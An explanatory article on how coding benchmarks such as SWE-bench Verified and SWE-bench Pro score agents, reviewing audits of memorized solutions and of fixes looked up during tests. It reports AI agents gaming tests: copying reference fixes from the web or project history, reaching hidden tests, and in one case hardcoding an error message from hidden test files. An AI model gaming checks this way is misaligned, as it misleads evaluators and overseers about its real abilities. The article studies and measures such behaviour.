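# Should Coding Models Be Judged on Code They Write or on Existing Code They Find?

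## What coding benchmarks score and where a solution can come from

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and an automatic way to grade the answers. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside groups rerun the tests to compare models from different companies. Early benchmarks asked for a single short function. Many now give a whole software project to a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. These abilities also let it come across code that somebody else has already written.

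Coding benchmarks still score a solution by automatically running it against a set of tests, and the task counts as solved if the tests pass. The score doesn't depend on whether the model worked out the answer, remembered it or found it somewhere, and people who build and use these benchmarks disagree about how much that matters.

### One task, from bug report to score

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark called SWE-bench, has the usual design. One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. A user had reported that Django accepted new usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. Django checked each username against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of a text and just before a final newline. Django's maintainers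 replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the whole fix, which changes two lines.

The agent gets the project's repository (its complete set of files) as it stood before that fix, plus the issue, which is the text of the user's report. It does not get the maintainers' fix, called the reference solution or gold patch, and it does not see the tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes two groups of these hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and should pass after a correct repair. For the username bug, one of them has to check that a name ending in a newline is rejected. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else.

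When the agent finishes, the evaluator applies the agent's changes to the code and runs both groups of tests. If any test fails, the task fails. Nobody compares the agent's code with the reference solution at this stage, so an agent that left the `$` alone and added a separate line rejecting newlines should pass too.

The pass rate is the share of tasks solved in this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of 500 tasks (97%), the highest pass rate on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. The leaderboard was last updated on September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the top scores can hardly get any higher.

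A pass rate also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, limits what it can access and runs the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which turns the model into an agent, from an evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades the results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a fairly plain setup. The model can run commands and edit files, and after every turn it gets a reminder of how much text it may still read and write. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's change history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. The same model can score very differently with another harness. Brand and Denain found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless.

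The evaluation group METR paid maintainers from three of SWE-bench's twelve projects to review patches that AI models had written. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that many of the pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project's code, that passed the benchmark would not be accepted into the project.

### Four ways to the same pass

Suppose a task asks for a function, `duration_seconds`, that converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds. The hidden tests check that "45s" returns 45, "2h" returns 7200, "1h30m" returns 5400, and "soon" raises an error.

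A model can work the solution out. It notices that digits and unit letters alternate, decides to collect digits until a letter arrives, and writes this:

```python
def duration_seconds(text):
    units = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    total, number = 0, ""
    for ch in text:
        if ch.isdigit():
            number += ch
        else:
            total += int(number) * units[ch]
            number = ""
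    return total
```

A model can also reproduce a solution from its training data, which is called memorization. If the task comes from a public project whose code was in that data, the model may reproduce the maintainers' version, perhaps down to the variable names, without reasoning about digits and letters. When a benchmark's problems or answers appear in the training data, evaluators call it contamination.

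An agent with a network connection can also look up the solution during the test. It can download the project's latest release, where the function already exists, and copy the function body. If a stray file in the test environment contains the solution, an agent can copy it from there instead.

The last route is reuse, meaning that the agent calls or adapts existing code as part of a new solution. Say it searches the project and finds that the settings module already has a function, `read_timeout`, which reads the same notation and returns one of Python's standard time objects. The new function then needs a single line:

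```python
def duration_seconds(text):
    return read_timeout(text).total_seconds()
```

Many reviewers would prefer this to the fresh loop, because the project then has only one piece of code to maintain for the notation.

All four versions pass, and each adds exactly one task to the pass rate. The worked-out loop passes even though it returns 0 for "90", which has no unit and should raise an error. None of the tests covers that case, so the fault doesn't lower the score.

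It is hard to tell from the submitted code whether a model memorized the solution. Anyone who knows the quirk about `$` will probably write the same two-line repair as Django's maintainers, so a match with the reference solution is weak evidence of memorization. Much of SWE-bench Verified consists of small fixes like this. Annotators estimated that 39% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. According to Brand and Denain, the fixes average five lines in the first group and 14 in the second. A mismatch is also weak evidence against memorization, because a model can rename the variables in code it remembers. Sometimes the issue itself suggests a repair. Unlike some other researchers, Brand and Denain don't consider this a leaked solution, because real bug reports often come with a suggested fix.

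The transcript, the full record of what the agent did and what came back, is better evidence of where some solutions came from. It records a download of a later release or a search that ends at `read_timeout`, but a solution recalled from memory may not involve any command. Anthropic says its teams do not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

There is also no sharp line between working out a solution and remembering one. A model learns Python from other people's programs, and the digit-collecting loop above is a common technique. We want to know whether the model could have solved a variant for which it had no stored answer, and passing one task once cannot show that.

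### Two views of what a score should reward

Some evaluators hold that a coding score should reflect code the model can produce itself. OpenAI compares contamination to sharing an exam's problems and solutions with students beforehand. The students may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than those who saw nothing. The worry is that such a score won't predict how well the model works in use. A company that deploys a coding agent mostly wants it to fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, so there is no later release to copy from. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argued in late 2025 that a test fails to measure how an agent will do in practice if the agent can read a project's future history, because a real agent could not "peek ahead" at someone else's fix. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination of the training data, since an agent can look up a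 fix even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

Others argue that programmers are paid to produce working code, so a benchmark should also measure the ability to find good existing code and judge whether it fits. A programmer who writes a date parser from scratch when the standard library has a well-tested one wastes time and may well add bugs. Adams, Patankar and Martin give this view some support in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, even though the paper describes their hunt for copied reference solutions at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. They call mapping a problem onto similar solved ones a key engineering capability, and they argue that blocking web search altogether would make the test less like the work it is meant to represent.

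Human maintainers reuse code in this way. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, in which the reference solution checks a configuration setting and then follows what another function in the project already does. The model under test edited the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on, and it failed.

The two views overlap a good deal. Anthropic's guide advises evaluators to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", and also asks for tasks that an agent can pass only by genuinely solving the problem. Neither view gives much reason to object to the agent that called `read_timeout`. The agent that copied from a later release is harder to judge, because finding working code is a real skill, but that code would not have existed in the job the test imitates. In *Reward hacking is swamping model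 intelligence gains*, written for the code-editor company Cursor, Jain grants that broad access may be part of the task in some tests, but sees a problem when access changes what the score means.

### From finding code to writing it

In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) scored search systems on how well they found existing code. They gathered about six million functions from public projects on GitHub and drew up 99 queries from common web searches. A system had to return the functions that best answered each query. Volunteer programmers rated some 4,000 pairs of query and function from 0 to 3, where 3 meant they would "copy-paste the code and make minor adaptations" or use the function from its library. Systems earned more credit for functions with higher ratings, and less for functions further down the list. The scoring did not involve running any code. The systems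 of the time were crude, and simple keyword matching was competitive with more elaborate neural networks. One common mistake was to return a function that did the reverse of the request, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string".

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) scored a model on code it wrote. OpenAI had trained the model, Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. For example, more than ten repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. The researchers therefore wrote 164 new problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests check the model's code.

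Chen and colleagues also argued for running tests in place of the older habit of comparing generated code with a reference text. Many different programs do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Their metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

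pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail, and the benchmark's score is the average over its problems. A model that passes on 20 of 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 66%. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The pass rate of a coding agent is normally pass@1.

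Solutions were scored by tests, so any code that passed earned full marks, wherever it came from. This mattered little while the problems were new. Chen and colleagues also thought copying was rare, citing a study in which under 0.1% of generated code appeared to match the training data, though a count of identical snippets would miss code that a model had remembered and slightly changed. But once they published HumanEval, later models could train on its problems. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) considered it unclear whether models had done so, because so little was public about their training data.

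SWE-bench replaced hand-written problems with realistic ones. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then dropped any that didn't make at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue has 195 words, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the reference solution has 33 lines. All the reference solutions were already public on GitHub, where model developers also get training data.

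"SWE-bench: Can Language Models Resolve Real-World GitHub Issues?" tests for memorization by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. Most models did about as well on both, and the paper concludes that models were unlikely to "cheat" by writing out a newer version of the project. Anthropic's Claude 2, for example, solved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones when it was shown the files that needed editing. The models solved so few tasks in either group that the comparison could have missed a good deal of memorization. They could not look up solutions, because they received only the issue and some files from the project and wrote their patches without any tools. They also seemed to reuse little code. In the handful of patches examined closely, they tended to write primitive code and ignore both outside libraries and the rest of the project. In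 the main test, where a search program chose the files, Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45.

Agents with a command line, and sometimes a network connection, have now replaced models without tools. The best score on the 500-task version has reached 97%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that version in February 2026, after finding in an audit that leading models could reproduce reference solutions or problem texts from memory.

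## SWE-bench Verified: solutions remembered from training

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It found many faulty tests and clear signs of memorization. The two problems are connected, because some faulty tests are very hard to pass unless the model already knows something about the original fix.

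### Tests that ask for more than the task does

OpenAI had already tried to clean up the benchmark in 2024, when three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI kept 500. For the new audit, it selected 138 of those 500 that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

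OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests require implementation details that the task never mentions, so a correct repair can fail. OpenAI calls these tests narrow. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests check for behavior that the task doesn't ask for, which OpenAI calls wide. The last seven (5.1%) had other problems. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and flawed tasks would be more common among these, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500.

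One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors. A user complained that Pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, the labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers put part of their fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that repairs the diagrams but calls its function `read_type_hint` fails with an import error before any test of the diagrams runs.

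OpenAI's example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its maintainers fixed three reported bugs in one function with a single pull request. The task describes only one of the bugs, in which the function misses 0 as a solution of xⁿ = a mod p when a is divisible by p, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

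These mismatches occur because SWE-bench uses tests that the maintainers wrote to check their own change, and the maintainers had no reason to allow for anyone else's version. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the successor benchmark SWE-bench Pro, found the same fault and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Suppose two agents understand the Pylint bug equally well, but only one was trained on later versions of Pylint, which contain `get_annotation`. That agent may well use the same name and pass while the other fails. The difference in their pass rates would then look like a difference in skill, even though it came from memory. But the same module has a function called `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows the local naming style might also choose `get_annotation` without having seen it.

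OpenAI caught one of its own models using memory in this way. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the maintainers of Django had added an option called `edit_only`, which lets users of a form change existing records but not create new ones. The issue doesn't explicitly ask for an option with that name, but the hidden tests need it. They contain calls along these lines:

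```python
modelformset_factory(Author, fields="__all__", edit_only=True)
```

Python raises an error when code calls a function with an option that the function doesn't have. An agent that had added an equivalent option called `allow_new` would fail at this line, even if its option worked.

GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works on a problem, that the `edit_only` option was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the option might not exist yet in the development version of Django 4.1 it was looking at, and decided to add it because the hidden tests would check for the new behavior. OpenAI concludes that the model knew Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version. That seems right, because a copy of the project from before the change could not have shown which version would introduce the option.

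GPT-5.2 remembered only a name and a rough date. It still had to write the option and make it work, so the pass came partly from memory and partly from new work. A check for copied code could easily have missed what the model remembered. The model might also have chosen `edit_only` without remembering it, since it is a natural name for an option that only allows editing.

### Fifteen turns of questioning

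To see how widespread memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests, then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change the model's general instructions, reword the question, or supply the first words of the answer for the model to continue.

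After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI's researchers then read the examples they published, one for each model. Some of these examples are more convincing than others.

Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest example of a remembered solution. GPT-5 gave it only a task ID, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the task and its fix word for word. This is the username bug described earlier, which the maintainers fixed by replacing `$` with `\Z`. Gemini described the bug and wrote out both changed lines, with the correct file and line numbers. The ID contains nothing about usernames, so Gemini can't have worked out the answer from the question.

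GPT-5 told Claude Opus 4.5 roughly what a fix to Astropy, a library for astronomers, was for and asked for the code involved. Claude named the right file and function, then quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code exactly. The fix deleted those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any agent that takes the test gets them in its copy of the project. Claude had clearly memorized a passage of Astropy, but it is harder to tell whether it had also memorized the fix.

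GPT-5.2 received a hint containing most of the title of an issue about Django's login function, which shouldn't query the database "when username is None". The model named the file and function and wrote the new check, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint contained nothing about passwords, so the password half of the check is stronger evidence that the model remembered the fix. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the check before some lines that look for the username under another label, such as an email address, which would lock out people who log in that way. The maintainers put it after those lines.

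OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the three models could recite in this way. The questioning was also very different from the benchmark, where an agent gets a bug to fix and nobody who knows the answer is prompting it to remember. OpenAI also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and such models don't set the top scores.

A model that can recite a fix may not have needed memory to pass the task, since a fix as small as the username repair is easy to write from the bug report. Memory raises the score only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed. To find those, an evaluator would have to compare a model that had seen the tasks with an otherwise identical one that hadn't, or test the model on altered versions of the tasks.

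OpenAI did neither, but it adds the `edit_only` run, in which a model recalled something unprompted during a real attempt and used it to fill a gap in the task. OpenAI also says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, because they have information that the task leaves out. It does not publish pass rates for seen and unseen tasks, so readers have to rely on the 31 surprising passes and the one transcript. If memory accounted for all 31 passes, it added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. The true figure could be lower, because some of the 31 may have been good guesses, or higher, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

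### Naming the faulty file from the bug report alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) mainly compared models' performance on SWE-bench tasks with their performance on similar tasks from elsewhere. If a model does much better on SWE-bench, general skill is a poor explanation. They distinguish two kinds of memorization. A model may have learned particular benchmark tasks and their fixes (instance-specific memorization), or it may have learned the twelve projects that SWE-bench draws on (repository-bias memorization), which gives it an advantage on any task from those projects, including new ones.

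In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between 2024 and mid-2025. Each model received the name of a project and the text of an issue, and had to name a file that needed changing without seeing any code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a file changed in the reference solution. Projects in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average, so blind guessing would almost never work.

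| Where the tasks came from | Tasks | Correct file named (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench (a random sample) | 200 | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | below 53% |

Some issues name the file or include an import statement that points to it. When Liang and colleagues removed those issues, models still scored highest on Verified, and their scores still fell sharply on outside projects.

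They take the decline over the first three rows as a sign of instance-specific memorization. The first drop is small, though, and can be explained without memorization. OpenAI's engineers picked the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make it easier to name the file. The newer issues had not gone through that selection either.

Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They deleted the functions that the fix had changed, asked models to write them again, and measured how much of the wording matched the real code. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench and 18.2% on newer issues. The last two sets come from the same projects and neither was selected for clarity, so the gap between them is better evidence that models had memorized the older solutions.

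The case for repository bias depends on the last row of the table. The outside projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are about as well known as any project in SWE-bench. It is hard to see why a model would be better at naming the right file in Django than in pandas unless training had somehow favored the benchmark's projects. However, the paper gives no file counts for these seven projects, and the right file is harder to name in a larger project or one with a less obvious layout.

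Knowing a project well is also a normal part of a programmer's skill. An experienced Django developer who hears about a problem with username validation would look for `validators.py` too. An agent taking the real benchmark can search the project, so it gains less from knowing where to look. The score is misleading when people use it to predict performance on unfamiliar code. A company's private software was probably not in the training data, so an agent that does well on twelve famous projects may do noticeably worse on it.

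In a third experiment, Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before the lines that the fix changed, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 11.7%. A passage can be as short as one line, so some matches may be what any good programmer would write next. The paper reports this experiment only for Verified, so there is no way to tell how many matches to expect by chance.

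None of the three experiments tested whether the models passed the tasks they seemed to remember. The experiments strengthen the case that memories of SWE-bench are common, but they don't measure how many points those memories add to a model's score.

### Changing the question a little

Rewording a question should hurt a model that relies on memory much more than one that understands the problem. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure memorization advantage, the gap between a model's performance on material it has seen and on similar material it hasn't. They didn't know everything in the training data, so they estimated the gap from how sensitive the models were to small changes in the input.

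For tasks written in English, they made five paraphrases, each further from the original wording. For tasks that start from code, they gave more and more of the variables random names, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged. The model answered each version three times. If s₀ is its average score on the original and s₁ to s₅ are its scores on the altered versions, then

sensitivity = the largest value of sₖ − sₖ₊₁, for k from 0 to 4

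The formula measures the steepest single drop, not the total decline. A model that scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30 has a sensitivity of 0.53, the size of its drop at the second change. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in five equal steps has a sensitivity of only 0.12. Djiré and colleagues read the sudden collapse as a possible sign of memorization.

The study tested eight open models: StarCoder, CodeLlama, WizardCoder, Magicoder, Codestral, OpenCoder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than the agents that now score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The study's 19 benchmarks did not include SWE-bench.

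StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming exercises, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which provides some outside confirmation of the result. But the training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder showed no comparable spike there, so the method can evidently miss material that a model was trained on.

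The result closest to SWE-bench is for Defects4J, a collection of 854 real bugs from Java projects. Researchers have often suspected that models memorized it, yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other bug-fixing benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of repairs to security flaws, it was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned something general from these bugs, or may have seen so many copies of the same code that renaming a few variables no longer affects their answers. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail on a reworded problem because it never understood that kind of problem.

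So we can't tell from these results how much memory contributes to today's SWE-bench scores. The approach is still more relevant to that question than a recitation test, because it measures how performance changes when the remembered wording is removed. An evaluator could try it on SWE-bench by renaming functions throughout a project and in its hidden tests.

### Scores without the suspicious tasks

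Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic checked whether memorization explained the improvement and published the check in April 2026 in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted patch with the reference solution and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that the patch came from memory. Evidence of memorization included exact copying of code that could have been written differently and distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic instructed the Claude model to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also looked for long stretches of matching comments. If either check flagged even one attempt by any tested model, Anthropic marked the whole task as possibly memorized,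 then recalculated every model's score without the marked tasks.

No cutoff for the auditor's estimate is obviously correct, so Anthropic tried the whole range. At its reference cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, and pointed out that the model had also improved on internal benchmarks that were in no training data.

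This is decent evidence about the difference between two models, but weaker evidence about how much of the 93.9% depends on memory, because both models may have remembered things that the auditor couldn't detect. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` and writes the rest itself might produce a patch that looks nothing like the original. Anthropic also found some evidence against its conclusion. As it put the flagged tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve.

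The auditor can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a solution to memorization when the model had found one by itself. In one run, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it, and seemed to remember the reference solution only at the end. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference, so a comparison of the patches would suggest memorization.

Anthropic checked for memorization more directly on a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It altered 100 questions or images so that the correct answers changed, and Mythos Preview did better on the altered set than on the original. The system card doesn't describe a similar test for SWE-bench. Altering a SWE-bench task means changing a working project and its tests, and many evaluators would rather write new problems.

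Later system cards include less about memorization. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and referred readers back to the April check. In July, it reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 and didn't mention a memorization check with that result.

Scores this high are hard to explain if OpenAI was right about the flawed tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of the 82 would score 83.6%. At 96.0%, Opus 5 must have solved at least 62 of the 82 in an average run. Perhaps many of these tasks were never close to impossible, and stronger models have become good at guessing what a maintainer would call a function. The models may also have learned the answers in training. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, three months after OpenAI published an audit that gives `get_annotation` and `edit_only` as names the tests check for.

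## SWE-bench Pro: solutions looked up during the test

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, had released SWE-bench Pro the year before. The tasks are larger than those in Verified, and many require changes to several files. Scale also tried to limit memorization. The 731 public tasks come from 11 projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. Scale hoped this would deter companies from training on the projects. It keeps another 1,134 tasks to itself, some of them from the private code of startups.

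The benchmark was hard at first. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%, while most leading models at the time scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. The licenses may have kept the fixes out of some training data, but the fixes were still on GitHub, where an agent with a network connection could find them during the test.

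### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

In June 2026, Cursor published a study of how often agents do this. Jain had an AI auditor read the task and full transcript for each of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8 Max, which is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor then decided whether the model had found the known answer. Cursor didn't tell the auditor whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't influence its decision.

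In 63% of the successful runs, the model looked up the fix. In 57% of all runs, it found the accepted pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it found the fix in the change history that came with its copy of the project. The maintainers of the original SWE-bench have since removed later changes from the history in their test environments, but Cursor used older copies.

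A few agents found more than the fix. One came across a web page that reproduced the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another got hold of hidden test files and hardcoded the error message the tests checked for.

Sometimes the test environment led the agent to search for an existing solution. One task involved a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing data. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the test machine because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

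Jain doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with the auditor, so it is hard to say how accurate the 63% figure is. But near-verbatim copying from a page the model has just opened should be fairly easy to recognize.

Cursor then closed both routes and ran the tests again. It replaced each project's history with a single snapshot and blocked network access, except to the registries where programmers download software packages. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of similar tasks in several programming languages.

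| Benchmark | Model | Lookup open | Lookup closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (very high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

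Opus 4.6, the oldest Anthropic model in the study, also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.8's improvement over it therefore looks smaller when models can't look up solutions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led by almost 15 points with lookup and by 6 without it. The order of models can also change. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, was just ahead of GPT-5.4 with lookup and 3.6 points behind without it.

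Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual also dropped more at higher effort settings, by 8 to 9 points at the two highest compared with about 4 to 5 at the three lower ones. Jain saw more attempts to find answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, so another evaluator using different prompts could get a noticeably different figure from the same model.

The closed score isn't a perfect measure of what a model can do without the answer. Blocking the web also removes documentation and technical discussions that programmers regularly use, which may account for some of the 14-point drop. The package registries stayed open, which may raise the score, because a registry may offer a later release of the project the agent is repairing, with the fix included. Jain describes the network control as a best effort.

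Cursor has commercial reasons to care about the result. It sells a code editor, trains its own coding model, and runs CursorBench, a benchmark built from private code. Jain recommends that kind of benchmark in the same article. SpaceX had just signed a binding deal to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026), and it completed the purchase in August (Moon, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, 2026). But Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor had no obvious commercial reason to publish that.

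### How much of the score depended on lookup

When Opus 4.8 could no longer look up solutions, it must have solved most of the looked-up tasks by itself, because its score fell by only 14 points. Looked-up solutions had made up 63% of its 87.1% score, or about 55 points. If it had failed all of those tasks without lookup, its score would have dropped to about 32%.

We can estimate how many. If Cursor ran each of the 731 tasks once, 87.1% is about 637 passes. The auditor's figure implies that about 401 of these used a looked-up fix and 236 did not. In the closed test, Opus 4.8 passed about 534 tasks. Suppose it passed the same 236 tasks again and none of the tasks it had failed before. The remaining 298 passes must then have come from the 401 looked-up tasks, which is about three quarters of them. In percentage points, the same calculation is

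(73.0 − 0.37 × 87.1) / (0.63 × 87.1) ≈ 40.8 / 54.9 ≈ 0.74

Cursor's totals don't show which tasks the model solved in both tests, so the true share of looked-up tasks that it solved in the closed test could differ from three quarters. The share would be lowest if the model solved all of the roughly 94 tasks it had failed in the open test and all 236 it had solved without lookup. It would then have solved only 204 of the 401 looked-up tasks, or about half. Blocking the web is very unlikely to have turned every failure into a success, so the real share is probably well above half. It could be higher than three quarters if the model failed some of the 236 in the closed test. All of this assumes that the auditor's labels are right and that the audited runs are the ones that produced the 87.1%.

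Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct count. It reports that an unnamed leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When Scale blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of the 351, or 68%. That is close to the estimate from Cursor's totals, even though Scale counted only verbatim copies from one website. The 114 tasks the model no longer solved are 15.6% of the benchmark, compared with Cursor's drop of 14.1 points.

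Chance accounts for some of the 114. An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even if the test hasn't changed. If an evaluator reruns only the tasks that the agent has passed, all of these changes count as losses. In an example from Dan and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 95.6% with one harness and 96.4% with another, but its results differed on 35 of the 642 tasks.

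Counting changes in both directions better shows how many are due to chance. Dan and colleagues cite such a count from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another group's repair of the benchmark. When that group blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If blocking had made no difference, we would expect about equal numbers of each. So chance probably explains only a small part of the 186, and most of those passes depended on leaked answers. Neither Cursor nor Scale reports how many failures became passes.

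Memorization is harder to rule out. Some of the fixes have been public for years, and a model that can't look one up may still remember it. The 237 tasks and the estimated three quarters are tasks that the model could pass without looking up the answer, but they can't be counted as tasks it worked out for itself.

The 63% measures how often the model took an available answer, and the 14 points roughly measure how often it needed one. A model may look up a fix it could have written because that is quicker, so the share of looked-up passes can greatly exaggerate the effect of lookups on the score. Whether looking up a fix is acceptable depends on the rules of the test.

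### What Scale counts as a violation

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and their colleagues at Scale (2026) also looked at how agents had passed, across a wider range of models. They audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for unearned passes, in which the agent passes the tests without showing the ability that the task was meant to measure.

They gave each run one of three labels. A run counts as "legitimate" unless there is evidence against it. It is "unearned" if the pass doesn't reflect a real solution to the task, and an "unearned violation" if the agent also got the pass by improper means. To call a run a violation, the judge needs evidence of three things:

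- **Mechanism:** the agent used a specific way around the test or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do so, unless the act is deceptive by nature.
- **Grade relevance:** the act affected the graded answer or the grading, or the agent meant it to.

In one clear violation, GPT-5.6 searched the project history of Ansible, a tool for managing servers, for the file it had to write. It found the change that had originally solved the task, read the whole solution, and submitted code that matched it almost line for line.

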